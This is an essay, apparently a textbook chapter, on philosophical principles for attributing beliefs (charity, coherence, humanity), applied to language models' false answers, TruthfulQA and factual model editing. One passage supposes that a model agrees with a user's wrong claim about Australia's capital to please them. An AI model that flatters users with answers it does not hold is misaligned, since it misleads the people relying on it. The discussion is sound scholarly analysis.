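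A sensible person can reasonably hold inconsistent beliefs. Someone who has written a careful book of 300 statements may believe each of them and also believe, as authors often say in a preface, that the book contains at least one mistake. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems more reasonable than an author who claims to have made no mistakes. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. It looks less strange if we describe her with credences. If she has a credence of 0.99 in each statement and treats them as independent, her credence that all 300 are true should be 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so she should be nearly certain that at least one is wrong.

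### Credences that add up

If an interpreter attributes credences, the natural standard becomes the rules of probability instead of logical consistency. No probability is below 0. A claim that is certain to be true has probability 1. If two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. So a speaker's credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1.

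Suppose a speaker has a credence of 0.7 that Canberra is the capital of Australia and a credence of 0.5 that it is not, which sum to 1.2. To see what is wrong with this, suppose she treats a credence as a fair price in dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. She will pay 70 cents for a ticket on Canberra and 50 cents for a ticket against it.

| | Canberra is the capital | Canberra is not the capital |
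|---|---|---|
| Price of both tickets | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Payout on the first ticket | $1.00 | nothing |
| Payout on the second ticket | nothing | $1.00 |
| Result | loses 20 cents | loses 20 cents |

She loses 20 cents whatever the capital is. If her credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.5 and 0.3, a bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents and collected a dollar. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The argument goes back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. She could refuse to bet, but her credences would still conflict, because she values the two tickets at $1.20 and together they are worth exactly $1.

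An interpreter who wants to credit her with coherent credences can look for the closest pair that adds up to 1. If *x* is the credence in Canberra, the other is 1 − *x*, and the interpreter picks the *x* that minimizes (*x* − 0.7)² + (1 − *x* − 0.5)². This gives 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers each of her credences by 0.1. Scaling both down in proportion would give about 0.58 and 0.42, so which pair is closest depends partly on how we measure distance.

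The new pair is also more accurate whatever the facts are. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If Canberra is the capital, the original pair scores 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, and the new pair scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If it isn't, the scores are 0.74 and 0.72. De Finetti proved that on this measure any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every case.

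The credences 0.6 and 0.4 may describe the speaker well if she was only careless with her numbers, but they don't fit her if she actually buys both tickets at 70 and 50 cents, because someone with those credences would refuse both prices. An interpreter who always replaced a speaker's credences with the nearest coherent ones would never find anyone incoherent.

Incoherence is easy to overlook in a language model because the probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens always add up to 1, as its final step makes them do. But suppose a user asks a model "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and then, in a new conversation, "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" The network might give "Yes" a probability of 0.7 the first time and 0.5 the second. These probabilities come from separate calculations, and nothing makes them add up to 1. Even if an interpreter may read them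 as credences, they can be incoherent, which is why researchers test models with differently worded questions.

### Actions that make sense

The third and strongest version of the principle brings in desires and actions. Lewis called it the rationalization principle, and in interpreting Karl he required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If Karl's arm goes up, we should attribute beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of expected utility, which is the sum, over the ways things might turn out, of the person's credence in each one times how much they would value it. Karl's action should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest, among the things he could do at that moment.

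Suppose Karl takes an umbrella to work. Carrying it has a utility of −1 whether or not it rains, getting wet has a utility of −10, and walking in dry weather without it has a utility of 0. If *p* is his credence that it will rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −10*p*, so taking it is better if *p* is above 0.1. But if Karl hardly minds getting wet and we count it as −2, taking it is better only if *p* is above 0.5. So we can't infer how likely he thinks rain is from this choice alone. We also need to see what he does on other days and when other things are at stake.

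Lewis's rationalization principle is easier to meet than Dennett's rule that a system has the desires it ought to have. Stich objects to Dennett's rule with the example of Brown, who collects spiders. They are worth no money and he doesn't find them pretty. Still, he spends his holiday in the Nevada desert, in heat he dislikes, looking for a species he lacks. Nobody ought to want that spider, so by Dennett's rule Brown doesn't want it. Under Lewis's principle he can want it, because wanting the spider and believing it lives in the desert make sense of his trip. Chalmers describes a similar link between belief, desire and action, on which a system desires something, roughly, when its actions would bring it about if its beliefs were true.

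Even coherent choices don't prove that someone's credences obey the rules of probability. Ramsey showed that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, we can describe the person as maximizing expected utility with credences that obey those rules. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that we can describe the same preferences using credences that break the rules, as long as we also change the account of how belief leads to choice. An interpreter who prefers the first description is assuming the coherence principle, because the choices fit both descriptions.

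In 2025, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed that a language model has the beliefs that best predict its actions, assuming it is rational. If a model only writes text, its actions are what it writes, so an interpreter can ask why it would write a given sentence. The agreement principle doesn't help answer this question, because it assumes that the model holds its sentences true.

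Suppose a user calls Sydney the capital of Australia, and a language model agrees. The model might want to answer correctly and believe that Sydney is the capital. Or it might believe that the capital is Canberra but want to please the user. If it only wants to please, it should answer "Canberra" when the user gives no hint. If it still says "Sydney", the first interpretation fits better.

Now suppose the same model can book travel. Asked to arrange a visit to the Australian parliament, it books a flight to Canberra. This is some evidence that it knew the capital after all, but not proof. It could believe that Sydney is the capital and that parliament sits in Canberra, just as the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague although the capital is Amsterdam. The interpreter would have to ask it where parliament sits, and perhaps whether that city is also the capital.

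The misstatement reading is harder to fit in when the model has no motive for misstating its belief. On this version, the model wants to answer correctly and believes that the capital is Canberra, but writes "Sydney" anyway. No reason could explain that answer, so an interpreter who follows the coherence principle is in the same position as with the boy's change. One such answer among many good ones can count as a slip, which we would explain by how the system works. An unlucky draw from the token probabilities would be enough. But if the model says "Sydney" half the time, the assumption that it rationally acts on a firm belief in Canberra predicts its behaviour badly.

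Fodor and Lepore would ask why the predictions should assume rationality. We expect tomorrow's newspaper because the newsboy has always brought it, and few of us have asked why he does. Similarly, someone who has watched a model long enough may know when it will say "Sydney" without attributing any reasons to it. This seems right about prediction. But a rule for attributing beliefs is supposed to help us work out what the model believes, and an interpreter who relies only on a record of past behaviour hasn't yet done that.

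### A consistent fiction

A novelist can invent a country with its own cities, railways and wars without any contradictions. Someone who believed every word of the novel could be as coherent as someone who believed an atlas. Their credences could obey the rules of probability, and they could act sensibly on their beliefs. Coherence therefore doesn't guarantee truth, and it also doesn't settle what the beliefs are about. The first problem may not worry an interpreter who only wants to know what someone believes, since people do have false beliefs, but the second affects what the interpreter is trying to find out.

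If we swap the names "Sydney" and "Canberra" in everything an ordinary Australian believes about the two cities, the result describes an opera house on Canberra's harbour and a parliament in Sydney. It is exactly as consistent as the original, because any contradiction in the new version would have a matching contradiction in the old one. An interpreter could say that a man who accepts all the swapped sentences is wrong about both cities, or that he uses "Canberra" to mean Sydney and "Sydney" to mean Canberra, and is right about nearly everything.

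Both interpretations remain coherent when the man acts. He wants to see the opera house, so he buys a ticket to "Canberra" and lands in a city with no harbour. On the first interpretation, he is surprised because he was wrong about Canberra, and on the second, because the plane has taken him to the wrong city. On either interpretation, he behaves the same way and has good reasons for what he does.

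We could settle the matter by finding out how he came to use the names. If he grew up beside the harbour and has called the place "Canberra" all his life, he means Sydney. If he got everything from a misprinted guidebook and has never been to Australia, there is a much stronger case that he is wrong about Canberra. These facts concern his contact with the two cities, and an interpreter who looked only at how well his beliefs fit together would have no reason to collect them.

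Davidson replies that he never meant interpreters to rely on coherence alone. In *Three Varieties of Knowledge* he pairs it with a principle of correspondence. The interpreter takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in similar circumstances. If the man points at the harbour and says "Canberra", we take him to be talking about the city in front of him. The beliefs we attribute to him then have to fit what he sees as well as each other.

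The reply is harder to apply to a language model trained only on text, which has never seen a harbour. It learned the word "Canberra" from sentences that people wrote, some of whom had been there and many of whom had copied someone else. It is more like the man with the guidebook, except that it has learned from millions of texts, most of which agree. An interpreter has to decide whether this indirect contact is enough for the model's beliefs, or quasi-beliefs, to be about Canberra rather than another city that fits the sentences equally well.

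## The man with the martini: interpreting so that errors can be explained

If a man is wrong about Canberra because he trusted a misprinted guidebook, his error is easy to explain. Richard Grandy, an American philosopher and logician, thought that interpreters should prefer to attribute errors they can explain, even when another interpretation would make the speaker right. He argued for this in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), using an example set at a party.

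### Paul at the party

Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass, but he is not a philosopher. The only man at the party drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, and Paul doesn't know he is there.

Paul is talking about the man in front of him, and he is wrong about both the drink and the profession. But an interpreter who follows the agreement principle would take him to mean the man in the garden, because that makes the remark true. Wilson's interpreter used the same method to conclude that Charles meant Julius Caesar. The method worked for Charles because people who say four true things about Caesar have usually heard or read about him. Paul has never seen or heard of the man in the garden, so his words fit that man only by luck.

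In *Knowledge and Content*, Siantonas (2023) gives the visible man a real martini too. The example still works because only the man in the garden is a philosopher. It is clearer if the visible man has a glass of water, as in a similar example Keith Donnellan used in 1966, because Paul's words then fit only the man he has never seen.

An interpreter who counts true remarks might still identify the right man if Paul kept talking. Suppose Paul adds that the man is tall, has a beard and is standing by the piano, and these three things are true only of the visible man. Three of Paul's claims are now true of the visible man and two are true of the man in the garden. But anyone listening would already have known whom he meant after the first sentence.

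Someone could also defend the agreement principle by separating Paul's words from his belief. Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a phrase can stand for one person while the speaker has another in mind. Perhaps "the man with a martini" stands for the man in the garden, and Paul has said something true by accident. Even so, the belief that led him to speak is about the man he can see, and it is false. An interpreter who assumes that Paul's belief is true will still misidentify it.

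Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, gives a version that uses a name. Paul says "John is a philosopher" because he has misheard someone nearby introduce a man called Ron as a philatelist, a stamp collector. By coincidence, a philosopher called John is in the garden. We can trace Paul's mistake from "Ron" to "John" and from "philatelist" to "philosopher", but nothing would explain how he came to have a belief about the John in the garden. Grandy commented that it is better to attribute to Paul "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth".

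### What the humanity principle requires

Grandy thought the purpose of translating people's words is to predict and explain what they do. We predict what someone will do by asking what we would do if we had their beliefs and desires. In principle we could instead collect all of those beliefs and desires and apply decision theory, but he pointed out that nobody does. Our method gives useful predictions only if the other person's mind works enough like ours. So under Grandy's principle of humanity, the interpreter should attribute to the speaker a "pattern of relations among beliefs, desires, and the world" as similar to ours as possible.

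Siantonas illustrates the point with two translations of a man's remarks. In the first, he wants to dance with his bride and believes that he will look clumsy. We can predict that he will dance anyway, because we know how much weddings matter to people. In the second, he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve the number of shots that Leeds United, a football club, have on goal. We have no idea what to expect from this man. He may be coherent, since if he wants Leeds to lose, his belief gives him a good reason to dance with an abacus, but we can't understand how anyone would come to believe that.

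The remark about explicable falsehoods suggests a simpler rule, that we should choose the interpretation that leaves the fewest errors unexplained. Paul's case shows that this rule differs from the requirement of similarity. If he means the visible man, he has made two errors, and we can explain both if he misheard someone or judged the man by his tweed jacket. If he means the man in the garden, he has made no errors. Neither interpretation then leaves an error unexplained, so the rule gives a tie.

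The requirement of similarity breaks the tie, because we don't form beliefs about particular strangers we have never seen or heard of. Grandy called this a causal theory of belief, on which a person can have a belief about a physical object only if they have had some causal contact with it, however indirect, such as seeing it or reading a report by someone who saw it. Alternatively, the interpreter could keep the simpler rule and extend it to beliefs that are true but unexplained, since a belief that is true by luck can need explaining as much as an error does.

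An interpreter who looks for minds like ours can also attribute some bad reasoning to a stranger. Most people who try Wason's selection task turn over the wrong cards, so the interpreter can attribute the same mistake to the stranger without searching for an unusual reading of the rule that would make the choice correct. Gibson follows the philosopher Edward Stein in reading Grandy this way, though Grandy's own example of a relation between belief and the world is the causal theory, which sensible believers ought to satisfy.

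Grandy agreed with Quine that a translation is suspect if it makes people deny the obvious. But he added that obviousness comes in degrees and depends on a person's location, expectations, instruments and past experience. The man who filled the glass at the tap finds it obvious that the glass holds water, but Paul does not.

### Two ways to explain an error

An error can be explicable from the speaker's position, meaning that we would probably have made it ourselves in the same place with the same information. It can also be explicable by its cause, meaning that we can say what produced it, whether or not we would have made it. Errors are often explicable in both senses, as Paul's is, but not always.

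| Error | Would we make it in the speaker's position? | Can we name a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Paul takes the water for a martini | Yes | Yes, the shape of the glass |
| A child thinks the moon is larger when it is near the horizon | Yes | Not with confidence, since psychologists still disagree |
| After a brain injury, a man thinks an impostor has replaced his wife | Only if the injury is part of his position | Yes, the injury |

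The man with the brain injury has a rare condition called the Capgras delusion. If his position consists only of what he sees and hears, we would not make his mistake, because his wife looks and sounds as she always did. If it also includes the damage to his brain, we probably would. If we keep adding facts about a person to his position, we eventually imagine being him in every respect, and then any error he makes is one we would have made.

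Causes are even easier to find, since every error has one. If any cause counted as an explanation, the rule against inexplicable errors would exclude nothing. So the cause has to explain why the speaker believes the falsehood, as the shape of the glass explains why Paul believes the man has a martini. Explaining only why the speaker uttered the words isn't enough. If a hiccup makes someone say "Sid" when starting to say "Sydney", it explains the sound but doesn't show that the speaker believes anything about Sid.

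With language models, it is easy to find causes that explain only the words. A random draw from the token probabilities fully explains how the model produced "The capital of Australia is Sydney", but it fits the mistake, misstatement and guess readings equally well. To support the mistake reading, the explanation must also show how the model could have come to believe that Sydney is the capital.

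### What a model's position includes

Before we can ask whether we would have made the same error in a model's position, we have to decide what that position is, and at least three answers seem reasonable.

The narrowest answer is the current conversation, including any documents or search results the software has supplied. On this view, what the model learned in training is part of the model itself, so its position is like that of a well-read person who has just been asked a question. If the model calls Sydney the capital of Australia because it relied on a web page in the conversation, we might have made the same error. A well-read person would have no excuse for it without such a page.

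A wider answer adds the text the model learned from. We then ask what someone who had read all of it, and had no other contact with Australia, would believe. If most of the text names Canberra, she would probably believe that Canberra is the capital, so "Sydney" is still hard to explain as a belief. If the text about a more obscure country were mostly wrong, her false belief about its capital would be as easy to explain as the guidebook reader's.

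The widest answer also includes the way developers trained the model. Suppose a school gave pupils marks for producing likely sentences, and later for answers that examiners liked, and always gave "I don't know" a low mark. Most of us would learn to give confident answers to questions we couldn't answer, without believing them. So if we include the training method in the position, we get a good explanation of why a model says something false, and it often favours the guess reading over the mistake reading.

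A person can already perceive, remember and draw simple conclusions before going to school. A language model usually starts with random weights, and training gives it both its information and its habits of using information. This makes it much harder to separate the information a model has received from the way it thinks, as an interpreter must do to say what we would have done in its place.

The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock thinks the word "position" causes trouble even with human speakers. To credit people with the beliefs we would have had in their position, we must first know that position, which partly consists of their other beliefs and desires. Gibson replies that we don't need to know these beforehand. We can take the speaker's physical situation as given and compare whole interpretations by how well the proposed beliefs and desires fit with each other and with that situation. Paul's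 companion can compare the two interpretations this way, knowing only where Paul is standing and what he can see.

This answers the charge of circularity for Paul, but it helps less with a model, whose physical situation is a rack of computers in a data centre and matters little to its answers. The interpreter has to treat the model's text as its situation instead, and must still choose how much of that text to include.

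### Lewis: what we would believe on his evidence

Lewis's principle of charity is close to Grandy's. We should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that we would have in his place, given his evidence and the life he has led. If someone has shown Karl a hundred forged maps, we should expect him to have false beliefs about geography. Lewis also assumed that people respond to evidence in a common way, so differences in their beliefs have to come from differences in what has happened to them.

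Siantonas gives the example of Karl, who sees a rabbit. Karl comes to believe that there is a rabbit in front of him and gives up any assumption that no rabbits live in the area. He does not conclude that the rabbit must have fallen out of a plane. His credences could obey the rules of probability and still lead him to that conclusion, so they must also have been sensible before he saw the rabbit.

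Suppose, with invented figures, that someone on a walk has a 0.5 chance of seeing a rabbit where rabbits live and a 0.001 chance elsewhere, perhaps because a pet has escaped. Before the walk, Karl's credence that rabbits live here is 0.05. After seeing one, it should be

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.96.

If his credence had started at one in a million, the same calculation would leave it at about 0.0005, and he would be nearly sure that he had met a stray. Both versions of Karl are coherent and reason correctly from what they see, so an interpreter who asks only for coherence has no reason to prefer one set of credences to the other. Lewis would attribute the first set, since nobody who has lived an ordinary life would start out thinking rabbits so unlikely.

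He applied the same test to basic desires. If Karl reaches for a mug, we should suppose that he wants coffee, not mud, unless something in his history would have made us want mud too.

For Paul's remark, Lewis's principle gives the same result as Grandy's, because Paul's evidence includes the glass he can see and nothing about the garden. Lewis's principle makes it harder to attribute the impostor belief to the man with the brain injury. An injury that changes how someone responds to evidence is not evidence, so it would not make that belief one that we would share. Attributing it to him would depart from Lewis's principle, but we might accept the departure because his behaviour fits no other interpretation.

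### Davidson: what the speaker is responding to

Under Davidson's principle of correspondence, interpreters also consider the speaker's surroundings, as in the case of the man who points at a harbour and says "Canberra". In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig finds three versions of the principle in Davidson's work. The first is that speakers mostly agree with their interpreter, apart from ignorance and explicable error. The second is that most of the sentences people hold true are true. The third, which Ludwig considers correct, is that people's beliefs are mostly true, especially those they form in response to their surroundings.

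He prefers this version because it gives an interpreter somewhere to start. If Kurt's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true, then the belief he expresses with "Es regnet" is probably about rain, since he holds it when it is raining and not otherwise. The interpreter can therefore work out what Kurt believes before knowing what his words mean.

But a belief usually correlates with more than one thing. Siantonas explains how McGinn used this against Davidson, with the example of a brain that a scientist keeps alive in a vat. Electrodes feed it the signals that a normal brain gets from the eyes, and it says through a loudspeaker, "There is a round red thing before me." No round red thing is ever there when it says so, but a certain electrode is always sending a current into the back of the brain. An interpreter who looks for what correlates with the sentence would conclude that it is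 about the current, and true. McGinn thinks this is absurd. His own method starts from the brain's experience and assumes that the brain trusts that experience, so he concludes that the brain falsely believes there is something round and red in front of it.

A model that receives only text is in some ways like the brain in the vat. When it agrees that it is raining in Leeds, its answer correlates most closely with the user's sentence about the rain. An interpreter who looked only for the nearest cause would say that the model's beliefs are about strings of characters. If she follows the causes further back, she gets to the user looking out of the window, and the model's answer is then about rain in much the same way as the belief of someone who has heard a weather report. Grandy's causal theory allows for this because it counts indirect contact, but it doesn't specify how far back the interpreter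 should go.

Davidson thought the principle of correspondence was more than a useful assumption. He argued that because language is for communicating, it must be possible to interpret any speaker from evidence open to everyone, and that this is possible only if speakers are mostly right about their surroundings. Ludwig doubts that this follows, because a language may only need to be interpretable by people who already share most of its speakers' beliefs. He adds that in practice we can do without Davidson's guarantee, because we know that other people have bodies and minds like ours and live in similar places, so we can guess well what they are thinking. We need some other assurance with language models, because they don't share our bodies or surroundings.

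### Williamson: what the speaker is in a position to know

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher who treats knowledge as more basic than belief, proposed instead in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that the interpreter should choose the interpretation on which the speaker knows as much as possible. This differs from choosing the one that gives the speaker the most true beliefs, because a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge.

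Under this principle we gain nothing by taking Paul's remark to be about the man in the garden. His belief would be true, but it wouldn't be knowledge, since he has no access to that man. If we take him to mean the visible man, he is wrong about the drink and the profession but knows other things about the man, such as where he is standing. Williamson can therefore explain why truth seemed to matter. We usually gain knowledge of things through contact with them, and what we know about them is true.

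The proposal is less useful for comparing errors. A false belief is never knowledge, so by this standard a mistake that anyone would make is no better than a bizarre one. To deal with this, Siantonas suggests that the interpreter should choose the interpretation on which the speaker has the best dispositions to know, meaning the habits of thought most likely to lead to knowledge. A traveller who reads the timetable boards in a railway station will know more about the trains than one who eavesdrops on the staff, even if the boards are occasionally wrong. So if the boards are wrong today, we should still take the first traveller to believe them.

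The same goes for the man with the guidebook, who has picked up a false belief through a habit that usually leads to true ones. A language model might have a corresponding habit of accepting what many independent texts agree on. An interpreter who attributes this habit to a model can explain some of its false beliefs by pointing to texts that agree but are wrong.

### Does Grandy's criticism reach Davidson?

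Grandy aimed his criticism at Quine, but people often treat it as a reason to give up the principle of charity in general. *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language* (2008) argues that the criticism is sound against the Quinean principle Grandy had in mind but does not extend to the one Davidson developed from it.

Good evidence supports the part about Davidson. He wrote that interpreters should allow for how likely different kinds of mistake are, and that disagreement about theory is more tolerable than disagreement about what is evident. Gibson notes that this is close to Grandy's view that agreement matters more where things are more obvious. In 1984, Davidson endorsed a remark by Lewis that charity aims at making the speaker intelligible, not at "sameness of belief". An interpreter who follows this advice would easily identify the man Paul means.

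The criticism applies most clearly to Wilson's rule. It applies less clearly to Quine, because his maxim covers only startling falsehoods, and it isn't startling for a party guest to mistake a stranger for a philosopher. Siantonas calls Grandy's reading of Quine dubious for this sort of reason, and Gibson also denies that Quine wanted to maximize agreement.

Davidson and Grandy still differ about some errors. Suppose a roulette ball has landed on red five times in a row, and a gambler bets on black because black is "due". On a wheel with one zero, the probability of black is 18/37 whatever happened before. Many people make this mistake, so Grandy's interpreter, who looks for minds like ours, can attribute it without hesitation. But as Gibson reads him, Davidson tells interpreters to attribute as few unjustified beliefs as possible. For Davidson, attributing the mistake therefore counts somewhat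 against an interpretation, though the gambler's other remarks may make it unavoidable.

Davidson also continued to give truth more weight than Grandy did. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) he wondered whether ancient people who seem to have believed that the earth is flat really had beliefs about the earth at all, since they were wrong about so much of what we know about it. Siantonas answers that believing in a flat earth was not especially unreasonable before anyone had compared the stars seen from distant places. Aristotle argued against named philosophers who held this belief. An interpreter who follows Grandy can count it as an ordinary false belief, which we would very likely have shared.

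### Minds unlike ours

If interpreters must look for minds like ours, a creature may turn out to have no beliefs simply because it thinks very differently from us. Critics call this parochialism. A standard that people adopted to understand their neighbours seems a poor basis for deciding whether a Martian believes anything.

Ludwig discusses a thought experiment that Stich borrowed in 1990 from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. We can imagine people for whom the inferences we find hard are easy and the ones we find easy are hard. They might see at a glance that a complicated theorem follows from some axioms, but struggle to get from "it is raining and it is cold" to "it is raining". Stich concluded that no particular set of inferences is essential to having beliefs.

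Ludwig doubts that we have really imagined such people. For their inferences to be the reverse of ours, they must have the same concepts, and someone who can't get from "it is raining and it is cold" to "it is raining" doesn't have our concept of "and". Perhaps they have another concept that we have mistranslated. This reply is strong when people always fail at the easy inference, but weaker when they usually manage it, which is closer to what we find in language models. Some of them have solved difficult mathematics problems while miscounting the letters in a common word.

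Stich accepted that our ordinary notion of belief is parochial. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), he argued that when we say what someone believes, we compare their state of mind to one we might express in the same words. One of his examples was Mrs. T, an old woman with severe memory loss who could say that President McKinley had been assassinated but didn't know whether he was dead. We hesitate to say that she believed he was assassinated, because her state of mind has so little in common with the one we would express in those words. Stich thought that such comparisons depend on who makes them and why, and that this makes our ordinary notion of belief unsuitable for a science of the mind.

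On this view, if we conclude that a very strange creature has no beliefs, we have found only that it is too unlike us for talk of beliefs to be useful. If the same is true of a language model, we could still use other terms to study how it stores information and why it produces false answers.

In "Mid-Term Examination", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett sorted theories of interpretation partly by how they deal with this problem. He contrasted a normative principle, under which we attribute the beliefs and desires a creature ought to have in its circumstances, with a projective one, under which we attribute those "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances" (quoted in Lander University's *The Principle of Charity*). He classed himself and Davidson as normative, and Grandy and Stich as projective.

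The two rules usually give the same results, because people tend to assume they would believe what they ought to. But the normative rule is less tied to our own way of thinking, since a Martian may reason well without reasoning as we do. The projective rule handles the gambler better, because his belief is common but one nobody ought to have.

Even a standard of good reasoning may be too narrow. Gibson argues this from Freud's account of the id, the part of the mind that seeks immediate satisfaction. The id may respond to a wish as if it had already come true, whatever the evidence. Gibson claims only that a part of the mind could work like this, not that Freud was right. If so, states that we would naturally describe as beliefs could form in ways that regularly break the rules of good reasoning. An interpreter who requires good reasoning everywhere would have to deny that they were beliefs.

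The choice between Dennett's two rules can change how we interpret a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital. If nearly all the relevant training text gives Canberra, the model ought to believe that the capital is Canberra, so an interpreter who follows the normative rule has some reason to think the model misspoke. An interpreter who follows the projective rule will remember that many people have read that the capital is Canberra and still believe it is Sydney. She can't rule out that the model has the same false belief until she has asked it more questions.

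## Learned falsehoods: a common misconception and a planted fact

An interpreter who suspects that a model has a false belief can look for its source in the model's training text. Sometimes the source is a popular error, such as the claim that humans use only 10 percent of their brains. In some recent experiments, researchers write thousands of false documents and train a model on them to see whether it will believe them.

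### How a popular error gets into a model

The claim about the brain is false. Scans show activity throughout the brain, and damage to almost any part of it does harm. But the first round of training rewards a model for predicting text, and many people have repeated the claim in writing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 percent of writers complete the sentence "Humans use … percent of their brains" with 10 and the rest with 100. If a network gives 10 a probability of *p* and 100 the remaining 1 − *p*, its average penalty is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). This is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A network that gave 100, the true figure, a probability of 0.95 would have an average penalty of about 2.11, so training would push it back towards the myth. If the software always picks the most probable token, every answer will contain an error that only 70 percent of writers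 make.

*Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophical article on why models hallucinate, cites a study of digitized books for the claim that the myth that humans use only 10 percent of their brains occurs far more often in print than the correct statement. This doesn't show that most writers believe the myth, since anyone who debunks it has to quote it, while few people have a reason to write that humans use their whole brains. A good predictor also learns which contexts the myth tends to appear in, so it may give the myth a high probability in a motivational article and a low one after the words "Neurologists have shown that".

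### TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) coined the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that the training text makes probable. They contrasted these with errors a model makes because it has learned too little. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, the language model GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643, an error it had not been taught.

For the TruthfulQA benchmark, Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested their early questions on GPT-3 and dropped the ones it reliably got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so "No comment" was always truthful.

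The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be careful, answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, while a human participant answered 94 percent truthfully. The gap is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had removed questions that GPT-3 could answer, and the participant could use the internet.

More surprisingly, larger models generally did worse. In one family of models, the largest was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Small models got some of their credit for uninformative answers. To test whether the questions were simply confusing, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each to turn it into ordinary trivia,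 and larger models then did better than smaller ones. When they reworded the original questions, the scores hardly changed. So most of the errors probably came from what the models had learned.

These scores are out of date, since developers have replaced all the models Lin and colleagues tested. Most of those models had gone through only the first round of training. A few newer ones did better but still fell well short of the human. *Language Without Propositions* holds that the typical hallucination today is a claim that occurs nowhere in the training text, though it concedes that this is hard to establish empirically. The old results still show what a model does when it learns to imitate people and little else.

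### Does the model believe the myth?

Suppose a model tells a user that people use about 10 percent of their brains, but its other answers about the brain are as good as a textbook's. The three principles apply to the five readings as follows.

| Reading | Agreement principle | Coherence principle | Humanity principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Best choice, with one false answer among many true ones | Good fit if the model also recommends exercises for the idle 90 percent | Best choice, since many people with the same reading make this error |
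| Misstatement | Not available, because the interpreter starts from sentences the model holds true | Good fit if all its other answers treat the whole brain as busy | Possible, if the model is repeating a stock phrase |
| Guess | Not available, for the same reason | Good fit if it is about as ready to deny the claim as to assert it | Little need for it, since the model has read plenty on the subject |
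| Reinterpretation | Tempting if "use" could mean "use at any one moment" | Needs further answers to test it | Little need for it, since the error has an explanation |
| No-believer | No support from this answer | No support unless no set of beliefs fits | No support, since people make the same error |

The reinterpretation is worth testing because it may be true that only a small part of the brain's cells fire at a given instant. If the model means only this, it should deny that anyone can "unlock" the other 90 percent. If it offers tips for unlocking it, the model means "use" in the ordinary sense and is wrong.

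To apply the coherence principle, it is useful to ask the model whether a surgeon could safely remove the idle part. If the model's answer is no, its answers don't fit together well. But many people who repeat the myth would also say no, and we think they never considered the two ideas together, not that they never believed the myth.

Someone who says "seven years' bad luck" when a mirror breaks, however, may only be repeating a customary phrase. A model could do the same, and on the misstatement reading it would believe that breaking a mirror only leaves broken glass. Lin and colleagues scored the answer as false either way, because they were measuring whether models assert falsehoods. They noted that it would be hard to decide whether a model "really 'knows'" an answer that it fails to give.

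The humanity principle gives the strongest support for the mistake reading. A person whose only source was an ordinary share of the model's training text would very likely make the same error, as many people have. A careful person who had read all of it might not, because people who correct the myth usually mention it and give reasons against it, while people who repeat it seldom mention the correction. But no human has read that much, and Grandy's interpreter looks for minds like ours, which often pick up such misconceptions.

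*Language Without Propositions* would in any case reject the reading on which the model is mistaken. It holds that a hallucinating model "is not mistaken about the world, but altogether indifferent to it", since training rewards plausible text whether or not it is true. This is a reason to doubt that a model believes the myth, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the model believes Paris is in France, which it learned in the same way, so the argument doesn't single out the false answer.

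### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In the early 2020s, researchers learned to change single facts inside a model without retraining it. In one standard example, they find the weights that link the Eiffel Tower to Paris and adjust them to link it to Rome instead. The model then completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced one such method, reports that the edits work in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. After a single edit, a model may place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when asked about the tower but still place it in Paris when asked about the city.

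*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) illustrates the result with two sample passages in its instructions for human raters. One places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and describes it as a symbol of Italian culture. The other places the Champ de Mars in Paris, near the Eiffel Tower. Each passage reads well, but they contradict each other.

Edits can also change more than the editor intends. *Language Without Propositions* describes an experiment in which researchers corrected a model that had given "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the correction, it answered "Windhoek" but also gave "Moscow" a lower probability as the capital of Russia.

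There is some evidence that an edit changes more than a word. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports that after the Eiffel Tower edit, patterns of internal activity connected with Roman history, mythology and the Church appear, and patterns connected with French history disappear. But this would also happen if the edit merely activated associations with Rome, so it isn't good evidence that the model believes the tower has moved.

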